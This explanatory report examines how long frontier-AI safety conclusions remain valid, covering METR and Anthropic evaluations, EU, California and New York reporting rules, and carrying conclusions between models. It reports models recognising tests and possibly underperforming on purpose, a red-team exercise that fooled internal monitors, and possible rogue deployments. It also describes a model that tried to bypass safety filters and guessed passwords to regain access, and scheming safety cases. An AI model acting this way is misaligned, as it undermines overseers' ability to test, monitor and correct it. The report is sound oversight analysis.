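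Results can also go out of date before they are published. METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and thought the model was a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check. It published them 47 days later, on 9 November (METR, 2026), and by then it was directing readers to its newer and better-informed assessment of Anthropic.

METR has since built harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates its capability measurements. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as Newsroom America reported. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgment and fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks should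 make a jump in programming ability visible again, at least for a while. A jump in research judgment would be harder to measure, because people have to do the scoring.

### Models that recognise tests

A test can also miss a jump because the model holds back. In its winter progress report, METR wrote that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better when they do. It was describing tests of behaviour, but it warned that capable models might also adjust their performance on other tests. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment.

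If a model deliberately underperformed on tests, a sudden advance would look like ordinary progress. Comparing its score with its predecessor's wouldn't fix this, because the error would affect only one of the two scores and so wouldn't cancel out.

In November 2025, METR argued that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was too unreliable to mislead evaluators in a sophisticated way without leaving evidence. METR judged from earlier models that its 80% horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours, so the model couldn't easily have distorted that judgment by holding back. But the argument gets weaker with each new generation of models. Only five months later, Todd estimated an 80% horizon of about six hours for Mythos Preview.

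One remedy METR was considering was to build simulations realistic enough to pass for real work, though it wasn't sure this was feasible. Another was to use *probes*, which look for signs in a model's internal activity that it is thinking about being tested. METR also thought companies could track worrying behaviour in real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

### Evidence from inside the company

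Some signs of a jump don't depend on how a model behaves in a test. One is *training loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data. Developers can predict it from the amount of computation they use, so a loss well below the prediction would be a warning during training. METR used a related check for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it was reassured by OpenAI's statement that the results matched the trend in effective compute. But loss doesn't show which abilities a model has gained. It could also miss much of the recent progress, since Epoch partly links the acceleration to heavier use of reinforcement learning after the main training run.

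Internal benchmarks come closer to measuring ability, and Anthropic's index did show the jump in Mythos Preview. A developer can run such tests on every checkpoint, months before an outsider sees the model. But the developer also chooses the benchmarks, and may improve its models on them more than on other work. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises this possibility but still interprets the scores as showing a real speed-up from one Anthropic model to the next.

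Staff surveys measure how much faster research is going, which is closer to the danger itself. In February 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos Preview, the geometric mean was about four times. That figure came from an optional Slack poll with 130 responses, in which people chose from a list of answers after seeing an example of 1.25 times. In a separate survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of being able to with three months of work on its tools. Nobody had thought that was possible for Opus 4.6.

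METR's early-2025 trial had shown that people are poor judges of their own speed, but the change between surveys may still be informative. If staff overestimate their speed-up by the same factor each time, the factor cancels out, and a reported rise from two times to four is a real doubling. That is a big assumption, since the poll was informal and Anthropic summarised the two results differently.

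It is also hard to estimate how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up progress, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity gave less than a twofold gain in overall progress, and that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. Greenblatt estimated that a true fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times, which is near the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as dramatic acceleration. Depending on the estimate used, the same survey result could be far from that threshold or almost at it.

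Todd suggested that outsiders watch AI companies' revenue and the rental price of AI chips, which had risen by about 30% in four months after years of decline. Both are hard for a developer to manipulate, but they are affected by many things besides capability and lag behind changes in it.

The most useful evidence therefore belongs to the developer, and an outside evaluator can use it only on the developer's terms. In autumn 2026, METR closely examined such evidence at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster.

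## July 2025 to mid-2026: reports due by date instead of by release

If only the developer can see a jump in its models' abilities, outsiders need a way to make it report before the next release. Between July 2025 and mid-2026, lawmakers in Europe, California and New York, and Anthropic in its own policy, addressed this by setting dates for reports. Under their rules, developers renew some account of the risks every three or six months, and most of the rules also require an earlier report if something important changes. GovAI describes the companies' first safety policies as a foundation for all three laws.

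### Europe's six-month rule

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, though the experts who led the drafting had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

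Before a signatory puts such a model on the market, it must give the EU's AI Office a *model report* explaining why the risks are acceptable and what safety margins it has allowed. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. These conditions serve in place of an expiry date. Larch, the invented company, might list a sudden rise in its internal scores, or permission for the model to approve code without human sign-off.

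A signatory has to update the report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its explanation. The code gives examples:

- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model has changed through further training, new tools or more computation per task.
- People are using the model in a materially different way.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
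- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

Together these cover most of the ways Larch's conclusion could fail. The last example would probably have covered Project Naptime's scaffold, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores without changing the model. The code requires these updates within "a reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of the problem, but sets no fixed deadline. A company that deliberately changes a model, however, must finish the new assessment before it offers the changed version on the market.

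A company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. The company is exempt if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model for every risk.

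The code allows intervals longer than six months in two cases. A company that is about to release a stronger model can wait almost seven months, and there is no limit for an unchanged model. People can still find better ways of using an unchanged model, and with no deadline to make the company check for this, it would then have to recognise the change as a reason to update.

Under the code, the model report must also describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must outline the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months, including with help from other AI systems, and how future models may differ. Each company must also estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. It can give a range or a probability distribution, but must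 explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate resembles METR's November 2025 forecast, except that the developer makes it.

### Three months in California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, still ties transparency reports to model releases. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of how far outside evaluators took part.

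Under the law, every three months a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The developer can specify "another reasonable schedule" instead if it tells the office in writing. This section of the law sets no maximum interval and doesn't say that the office has to agree to the schedule.

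The law also doesn't clearly oblige a developer to carry out a new assessment each quarter, because it asks for a summary of "any assessment". On a literal reading, a developer that assessed nothing since the last summary would have little to send. It must still publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight, and must review that framework at least once a year. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

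New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so no developer had to report under it in 2026. It also calls for summaries about internal use to be sent every three months to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a developer can use a different schedule only if the department agrees. That small difference in wording could matter a lot because it gives the regulator control of the interval.

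| Rule | What calls for a new report | Longest interval | What the developer reports about internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | release, or a change that materially undermines the case for acceptable risk | six months for the most capable models on the market, with exemptions | past and expected use, and six-month development plans |
| California, SB 53 | release of a new or substantially modified model | three months for internal use, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk |
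| New York, RAISE Act | release of a new or substantially modified model | three months for internal use, or another reasonable schedule the department accepts | summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk |

### What the rules can miss inside a company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these three regimes and a proposed US federal law, and identifies three gaps that could leave internal models without the oversight lawmakers intended.

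It is uncertain which internal models the rules cover. Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. They separately call for developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. In Europe, the detailed model report is due when a model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would still fall under the AI Act, because a company that builds a model into a system for its own use may count as having placed the model on the market. But the boundaries remain untested, and Kwon and Casper expect regulators to learn about a purely internal model mainly from the company's high-level safety framework.

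Continuous change creates another gap. Customers want stable versions of a product, but a company can retrain its internal model or connect it to new tools every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a developer assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, yet the developer might have judged each change too small to report. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 4% a week. Few people would call that material, but it compounds to 68% over 13 weeks.

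A developer could avoid this by comparing its model with the one in its last report instead of with the previous version. The EU code uses this comparison in its exemption for unchanged models, but its general rule on updates leaves companies more room to judge each change separately.

Users, researchers and journalists may notice problems with a public model even if the developer doesn't report them. Nobody outside the company sees an internal model, so regulators still can't independently determine whether it exists, what it can do or how the company uses it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant and have live access to monitoring data. The two states will get summaries of risk assessments without the test results behind them. New York also requires developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models.

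Incident reports help a little. California requires most of them within 15 days, and New York requires them within 72 hours. However, they describe failures and reveal little about the ordinary use that came before.

This last gap seems the most serious for judging how long a conclusion stays valid. More frequent reports reduce the effect of continuous change, but a regulator who gets an unverifiable summary every month still can't tell whether the summary's conclusion is correct. Checking also requires staff, and when the EU code came out, the experts who had led work on its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

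### Anthropic's risk reports

In early 2026 Anthropic was still reporting by release. On 10 February it published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic explained that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it introduced a rewritten policy built around *risk reports*, which assess its models as a group at regular intervals.

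Under the version in effect from 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a *coverage date*, at most 30 days before publication. It covers every model that is public on that date, and any internal model that Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either through automated research or through misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic can leave out other internal models if it considers them only slightly riskier than the ones it has already covered.

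Anthropic added the coverage date in July. It wanted risk reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months. It expected this to be easier if staff didn't have to incorporate very recent changes at short notice.

Anthropic must produce a separate analysis before the next report is due if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must also do so if it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than all of those models. It has 30 days from that determination to publish the analysis, but it still has no deadline for making the determination.

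The policy also requires each report to discuss how Anthropic decided to start using riskier internal models since the last report, and whether those decisions still seem reasonable in light of new information. Each report must also describe noteworthy changes to safeguards. This helps readers check whether safeguards stayed as they were, but if Anthropic weakens one a week after publishing, they might not learn of it for almost six months. Anthropic does promise to try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

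For the forward-looking part of each report, the policy requires only Anthropic's plans for monitoring and reducing the risks. Unlike the EU code, it doesn't require Anthropic to state the conditions under which its conclusion would fail.

### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. On 8 May, METR published a review of that part of the report. It agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it.

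Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions allowed only coarse answers, and their framing could have influenced the responses. METR had also found in its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as negative ones.

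METR also objected that the argument itself did not account for the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research before fully automating it. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but the review came out three months after the model's release, and Anthropic's staff had been using the stronger Mythos Preview since 24 February, the day the new policy took effect. People can become more confident about a model the longer it is in use, but by then another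 model may matter more.

METR published two versions of its review. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make before the report became public. The expected changes suggest that Anthropic accepted at least some of METR's criticism.

The review appeared nearly ten weeks after the end of February. Anthropic's policy now asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but it requires a full outside review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge the conclusion for themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review. If a review takes ten weeks, readers have both the report and the review for about three weeks before a new report replaces them when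 reports are three months apart, and for about 16 weeks when they are six months apart.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR published its first *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May 2026, the day its six-month forecast for OpenAI ended. The report covered February and March 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared private information, including how they used those models.

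METR organised the work around what AI agents inside the companies could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether existing safeguards would stop them. It measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It judged behaviour mainly by incidents from real work and from its own tests, including some incidents the companies had reported to it privately. It put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment.

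To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because they had to reason in text that monitors could read.

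METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small unauthorised deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected one from a determined effort to shut it down.

METR wrote that its broad analysis and deep access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier work had needed. It considers periodically assessing a company much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its release. Including the internal models also helps in deciding how long a conclusion stays valid, because the assessment then doesn't need an allowance for the developer's head start.

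But METR did not publish the assessment until 49 days after the end of March and 107 days after the start of February. It worded its conclusion in the past tense, and warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. METR's November 2025 claim was heavily qualified, but it covered the next six months at one company. The May 2026 assessment drew on much better evidence about four companies, but its claim was about a period that was already over.

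### How old the evidence gets

A report's evidence is oldest just before the next report appears:

$$\text{greatest age} = \text{age at publication} + \text{interval between reports}$$

Suppose Larch switches to reporting every six months on all its models, public and internal. It stops collecting evidence on 1 April, publishes on 1 June and plans its next report for 1 December. The evidence is two months old when readers first see it and eight months old by the end of November, when they are still relying on it. Its average age over those six months is five months.

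The same calculation works for other schedules. The last two columns show how much the best models' time horizons would grow over the greatest age.

| Schedule | Age at publication | Interval | Greatest age | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 2 months | 6 months | 8 months | 2.2x | 4.0x |
| Anthropic, longest interval | 1 month | 6 months | 7 months | 2.0x | 3.4x |
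| EU code, if the evidence is new | none | 6 months | 6 months | 1.8x | 2.8x |
| Anthropic, shortest interval | 1 month | 3 months | 4 months | 1.5x | 2.0x |

These figures are somewhat generous to Anthropic. A report's coverage date determines which models and practices it describes, but Anthropic may have run some of the tests well before that date.

For Larch, the age of the evidence cancels out the benefit of including internal models. In the less favourable version of its earlier calendar, the danger was six months of growth away on 1 June, minus a two-month head start, so the conclusion ran out at the start of October. Now there is no head start to subtract, but the six months begin on 1 April, when Larch stopped collecting evidence. Each month spent on writing and review shortens the conclusion's validity as much as a month of head start did, so the conclusion still runs out at the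 start of October, two months before the next report.

New events can go unreported for just as long. If Larch stops collecting evidence for its December report on 1 October, the report can include the jump in scores on 15 August and the new permission granted on 3 September. If Larch had instead granted the permission on 2 October and reported only on scheduled dates, the permission might not appear in a report until the following June.

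### Whether to rely on dates or on triggers

Everyone will know that Larch's report is late if it isn't published on 1 December. But if Larch publishes nothing after the jump in August, outsiders can't tell whether there was no jump, Larch missed it, or Larch decided it wasn't important enough to report. Kwon and Casper criticise triggers mainly because the company decides which changes are material. They object to fixed dates because a system in constant use can change too much between them.

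When a company does recognise a change, a trigger can lead it to publish a risk analysis much sooner than the calendar rule requires. Anthropic published its separate risk analysis of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Under the calendar rule alone, it could have waited until August, when its next risk report came out. However, Anthropic announced the model the same day, so the announcement may have prompted the analysis more than any internal finding did.

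More frequent reports would also limit the delay, but they leave less time for outside reviews and for thorough tests, as Anthropic found with its original three-month interval. A simple model can compare the two approaches. Suppose a company recognises and reports a fraction $q$ of important changes within $d$ months, and the rest wait for the next scheduled report. If changes are equally likely at any time, then

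$$\text{average delay} = q\,d + (1-q)\left(\text{age at publication} + \frac{\text{interval}}{2}\right)$$

With Larch's six-month schedule and no triggers, the average delay is five months. Halving the interval to three months reduces the delay to 3.5 months. Keeping the six-month interval but adding a trigger that catches half of all changes within a month reduces it to 3 months. So even an unreliable trigger can shorten the delay more than doubling the number of scheduled reports does.

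But the average applies to dangerous changes only if the trigger catches them as often as it catches harmless ones. A company has the strongest reasons to call a change immaterial when reporting it would delay a valuable model, and a model that hides its abilities might not set off a trigger. The longest possible delay with the unreliable trigger is still eight months, compared with five under the three-month schedule. So a fixed date is still needed as a backstop, and it should be early enough for the conclusion to hold even if every trigger fails.

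Companies could make their triggers more reliable by choosing them in advance and stating them precisely. A trigger such as "a material change in capability" leaves almost everything to judgment. Larch could instead promise a new assessment whenever its internal scores rise twice as fast as the previous trend for two months, or whenever a model gains permission to approve code. Such promises would fit naturally in the EU code's list of conditions, though the code doesn't require them to be measurable. Someone outside the company would still need access to the scores and permission records to check that the company had kept its promises.

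## 2026: conclusions carried over from one model to the next

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released models so quickly that a thorough investigation of one could easily end after the next had arrived. Both companies based part of their conclusions about new models on what they had already concluded about older ones. A developer that argues this way only has to show that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, which takes much less work than starting again. These are the release dates of some of their main models up to July:

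| Company | Model | Release in 2026 | Days since the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, limited | 61 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 54 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June, limited | 113 |

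The median of Anthropic's four gaps between models is about 50 days. Counting Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, lowers the median to between 23 and 45 days, depending on its release date. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 between the two models listed, so the median of its two gaps is about 57 days. Outside reviewers can't work that fast. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, by which time Anthropic had released two more models.

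### From Fable 5 to Opus 5

Opus 5 is the clearest example of a carried-over conclusion. Anthropic had rated the risk from misaligned actions by Fable 5, which came out six weeks before Opus 5, as very low. It gave Opus 5 the same rating because it judged that the new model was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying behaviour.

The assessment of Fable 5 was itself an update of Anthropic's April analysis of Mythos Preview. For Opus 5, Anthropic again referred readers to that analysis for its background expectations and its monitoring of internal use. The conclusion about Opus 5, which was released in July, therefore depends partly on a description of the company's practices in April.

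Anthropic collected new evidence about Opus 5. On two tests of whether a model can misbehave without a monitor noticing, Opus 5 succeeded more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview. In internal use, it tried to bypass safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, about as often as Mythos 5. An intermediate version of Opus 5 that was accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic thought such actions served the user's task and added little risk.

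The claim that Opus 5 is no more capable is harder to establish. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index it scored 162.1, the highest score Anthropic had measured, against 161.3 for Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. Anthropic called the two scores statistically indistinguishable. The 95% intervals are 158.0 to 167.3 and 157.3 to 165.4, so if the errors were independent, the uncertainty in the difference would be

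$$\sqrt{4.65^2 + 4.05^2} \approx 6.2 \text{ points}$$

in each direction. Opus 5 could then be as much as seven points ahead. That is about five months of progress at the pace before Mythos Preview, or three months at the faster pace Anthropic estimated from Opus 4.5 onwards. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors in the benchmarks affect both models. But failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that any difference must be small.

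Anthropic's own research tasks don't settle the matter either. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 at speeding up low-level code and at a hard version of a task on making model training faster, but worse at forecasting and at writing a compiler. It beat the top human performance thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer uses them to rule out a danger. (It ran these tests on an earlier version of Opus 5 that it considered representative.)

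For automated AI research, Anthropic relied on the same two grounds as for Mythos 5. Its staff had used the model extensively and didn't think it was close to replacing them, and its internal measures showed no sustained, AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic added that a practical jump in ability would probably have led to heavier internal use, which it hadn't seen. This is better evidence than the benchmark scores, though Anthropic publishes only part of it.

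The reasoning looks weakest for biological weapons, which are mainly a misuse risk. Because Anthropic thought Opus 5 didn't go beyond Mythos 5, it ran only automated tests and skipped the trials with human participants. On those tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic's evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger included a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs on one attempt and none on the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

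That is a real weakness, but the evidence for it comes from three runs, and later training might have fixed it. Anthropic also acknowledged that automated tests may miss some of the risk from a model that makes biological research more productive. Trials with people would have been a better way to look for that risk.

### GPT-5.4 and its predecessors

OpenAI relied less on older models, using them as supporting evidence for a conclusion based on tests of the new one. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives its conclusion on AI self-improvement in one sentence: tests of the final checkpoints indicated that, "like its predecessor models", GPT-5.4 had no plausible chance of reaching the company's High threshold.

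For other dangers, OpenAI carried over the opposite finding. It kept treating the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5.2, and in cybersecurity, as it had GPT-5.3-Codex. This finding is much safer to carry over, because an error means OpenAI used safeguards it didn't need, while wrongly assuming a danger is absent may leave it with no safeguards against that danger. The approach still depends on old safeguards working, though, and for biology OpenAI referred readers to the ones it had described for GPT-5 seven months earlier.

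OpenAI also checked directly whether a model behaves like its predecessor. It took real conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply. An automated system then checked the new replies for prohibited content and several kinds of deception. OpenAI mainly looked for signs that the new model was worse, and said it would have investigated further if it had found a more substantial decline. Because the requests are realistic, a model is less likely to recognise them as a test. But replacing one reply can't show what a model would do over hours of independent work, where problems later arose with OpenAI's long-running model.

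Comparisons between models also depend on keeping the same tests. OpenAI measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5.4 was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 and slightly easier than GPT-5.2, with large drops in two groups of tests. After reading samples, OpenAI thought much of the decline came from flaws in the grading. It plans to omit two of the tests from future system cards until it improves them. That is sensible if the tests are faulty, but in the meantime readers can't use them to see whether the next model is harder to monitor.

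### When a conclusion can be carried over

Carrying over a conclusion is sound if the new model is no more capable than the old one in the ways that matter for catastrophic risk, and if its training, tools and permissions are similar. The second condition matters because a model trained differently might have learned different aims, and a model with more permissions, like the one at the invented company Larch in September, has more opportunities to do harm.

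Opus 5 meets these conditions fairly well for autonomous dangers. Its overall capability was close to that of Mythos 5, Anthropic monitored it in the same way, and it was better aligned on most measures in a new round of behavioural tests. Its safeguards differed slightly from Fable 5's because Anthropic now allowed all users to have the model search source code for security flaws. This change matters more for misuse than for what the model might do on its own.

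The older conclusion must also still be valid, because carrying it over doesn't make it last longer. Suppose Larch releases a second model on 20 July that is no more capable than the one from June. The June conclusion can cover it, but in the less favourable version of Larch's calendar that conclusion still expires at the start of October. The expiry date depends on how fast Larch's best models are improving, including unreleased ones. A new model that is no better than an old one gives little information about that rate.

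### How small steps add up

A developer can also carry over a conclusion to a model that is slightly more capable, if the original conclusion left some margin. METR's August 2025 findings on GPT-5 allowed for a further improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5, a factor of 1.49 in time horizon. If every new model improves on the last by this factor, the horizon after $n$ steps is

$$h_n = 2\text{ h }17\text{ min} \times 1.49^{\,n}$$

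Five steps bring the time horizon to nearly 17 hours, and a sixth brings it to about 25, past the 20-hour ceiling that METR set in November 2025. Each of these models would count as an incremental improvement on the one before, but the last would have a time horizon 11 times as long as GPT-5's.

Frequent releases make this problem worse because they divide the same progress into smaller steps. If a company releases a model every 50 days, its models' time horizon can double every 87 days without any release improving on the last by more than a factor of 1.49. At that rate, the horizon would grow 18-fold in a year. A rule that compares each model only with its predecessor could miss all of this growth.

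Measurement error can have a similar effect. On Anthropic's index, a gain of three points between two models would be hard to distinguish from chance if the errors in their scores were independent. Five such gains would add up to 15 points, about a year of progress at the pace before Mythos Preview.

As with daily changes to an internal model, the remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed point, here the last model that was thoroughly assessed. Anthropic partly did this with Opus 5, which it found substantially stronger "across the board" than its direct predecessor, Opus 4.8. It compared Opus 5 instead with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose risks it had examined more closely and which were already near the limit of what it had judged acceptable to release. But it had assessed Fable 5 partly by reference to Mythos Preview, so Opus 5 was already two steps removed from the full analysis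 of April.

### What triggers a new assessment

The choice of comparison also matters in Anthropic's policy. In February 2026, Anthropic promised that if it released a model significantly more capable than any in its latest risk report, it would discuss how the new model changed the report's risk analysis. The point of comparison stayed fixed for three to six months, so a series of small improvements would eventually have triggered the requirement.

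Anthropic revised its approach to these updates in May. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. If a short analysis in a system card counts, the standard for comparison could rise a little with each release, and small steps might never trigger the rule. This could continue only until the next scheduled risk report. In practice, Anthropic publishes a system card with every release and discusses in it whether the new model changes its overall assessment, so the bigger question is how thorough that discussion has to be.

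Neither version defines "significantly more capable" with a number. Anthropic's earlier policy did give numbers for when to test again, and those rules did well in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), in which the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria. The criteria included how clearly a developer commits to testing at regular intervals and how its policy accounts for later improvements from fine-tuning, tools and similar methods.

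| Developer | Frequency of testing | Allowance for later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | 100% | 50% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 0% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon, xAI, Cohere | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic got full marks because it was the only developer to set its testing intervals in both time and compute. Naver, a South Korean technology company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Microsoft promised tests at least every six months to see what later improvements had added. OpenAI scored zero, which suggests that it had dropped the compute rule included in its 2023 framework.

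Anthropic's 100% is out of date because Stelling and colleagues graded the policy from before the February 2026 rewrite. The new policy's rules for updates between reports would probably score lower on this criterion. The grades measure only what a company promises in its safety policy. A developer may test more often than it has promised, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5.4, and a company with a precise schedule may run poor tests. But without a promise, outsiders can't tell whether a test is overdue. Anthropic scored highest across all 65 criteria, with only 34%, and the median was 18%.

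### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind uses a safety margin to cover models that it hasn't tested yet. It defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets an *alert threshold* below each one. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the critical level either. In 2025 it reported that an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of these thresholds.

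Unlike the argument for Opus 5, this one can cover models that are more capable than the one tested. Like Anthropic's old safety buffer, the gap between the two levels has to be larger than the growth between tests. If time horizons were the measure (DeepMind uses its own tests), the requirement would be

$$\frac{\text{critical level}}{\text{alert threshold}} \geq 2^{\,\text{interval}/\text{doubling time}}$$

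If tests are six months apart and the doubling time is seven months, the critical level has to be at least 1.8 times the alert threshold. If DeepMind chose that gap and the doubling time turned out to be four months, a model just below the alert threshold would have successors 56% above the critical level by the next test. The gap needed also depends on the interval between tests, and DeepMind's policy hardly commits it to one, as its score of 10% for testing frequency indicates.

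### A safety case for four months

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025 DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. To do that, a model would need to match the best humans at acting unnoticed, and also understand its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. The company expected the argument to cover "immediate successors" within four months, so it had set a time limit on a conclusion half a year before METR did.

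Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument by the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for being unusually explicit about its structure. But they wanted DeepMind to justify how long the case would stay valid and to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They found the four-month limit informal and lacking measurable criteria. They warned that without such criteria, even a well-built case "degrades silently" as the model and its uses change.

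Their main reason was that developers are working to add the abilities the safety case says are missing. An agent that understands its situation can do more useful work without supervision. Finding a way to act unnoticed takes creativity and planning, which customers want for other purposes. Deception draws on an understanding of what other people think, which also makes a chatbot better. DeepMind's researchers could therefore weaken the safety case just by succeeding at their ordinary work.

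The reviewers also couldn't tell exactly what the case covered. DeepMind hadn't specified whether the "AI model" included its tools and memory, or what would happen when it updated the model. "Internal deployment" might mean use within DeepMind or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. This makes it difficult to carry the conclusion over to a successor, because outsiders who don't know the original model's tools and permissions can't check whether the successor's are similar.

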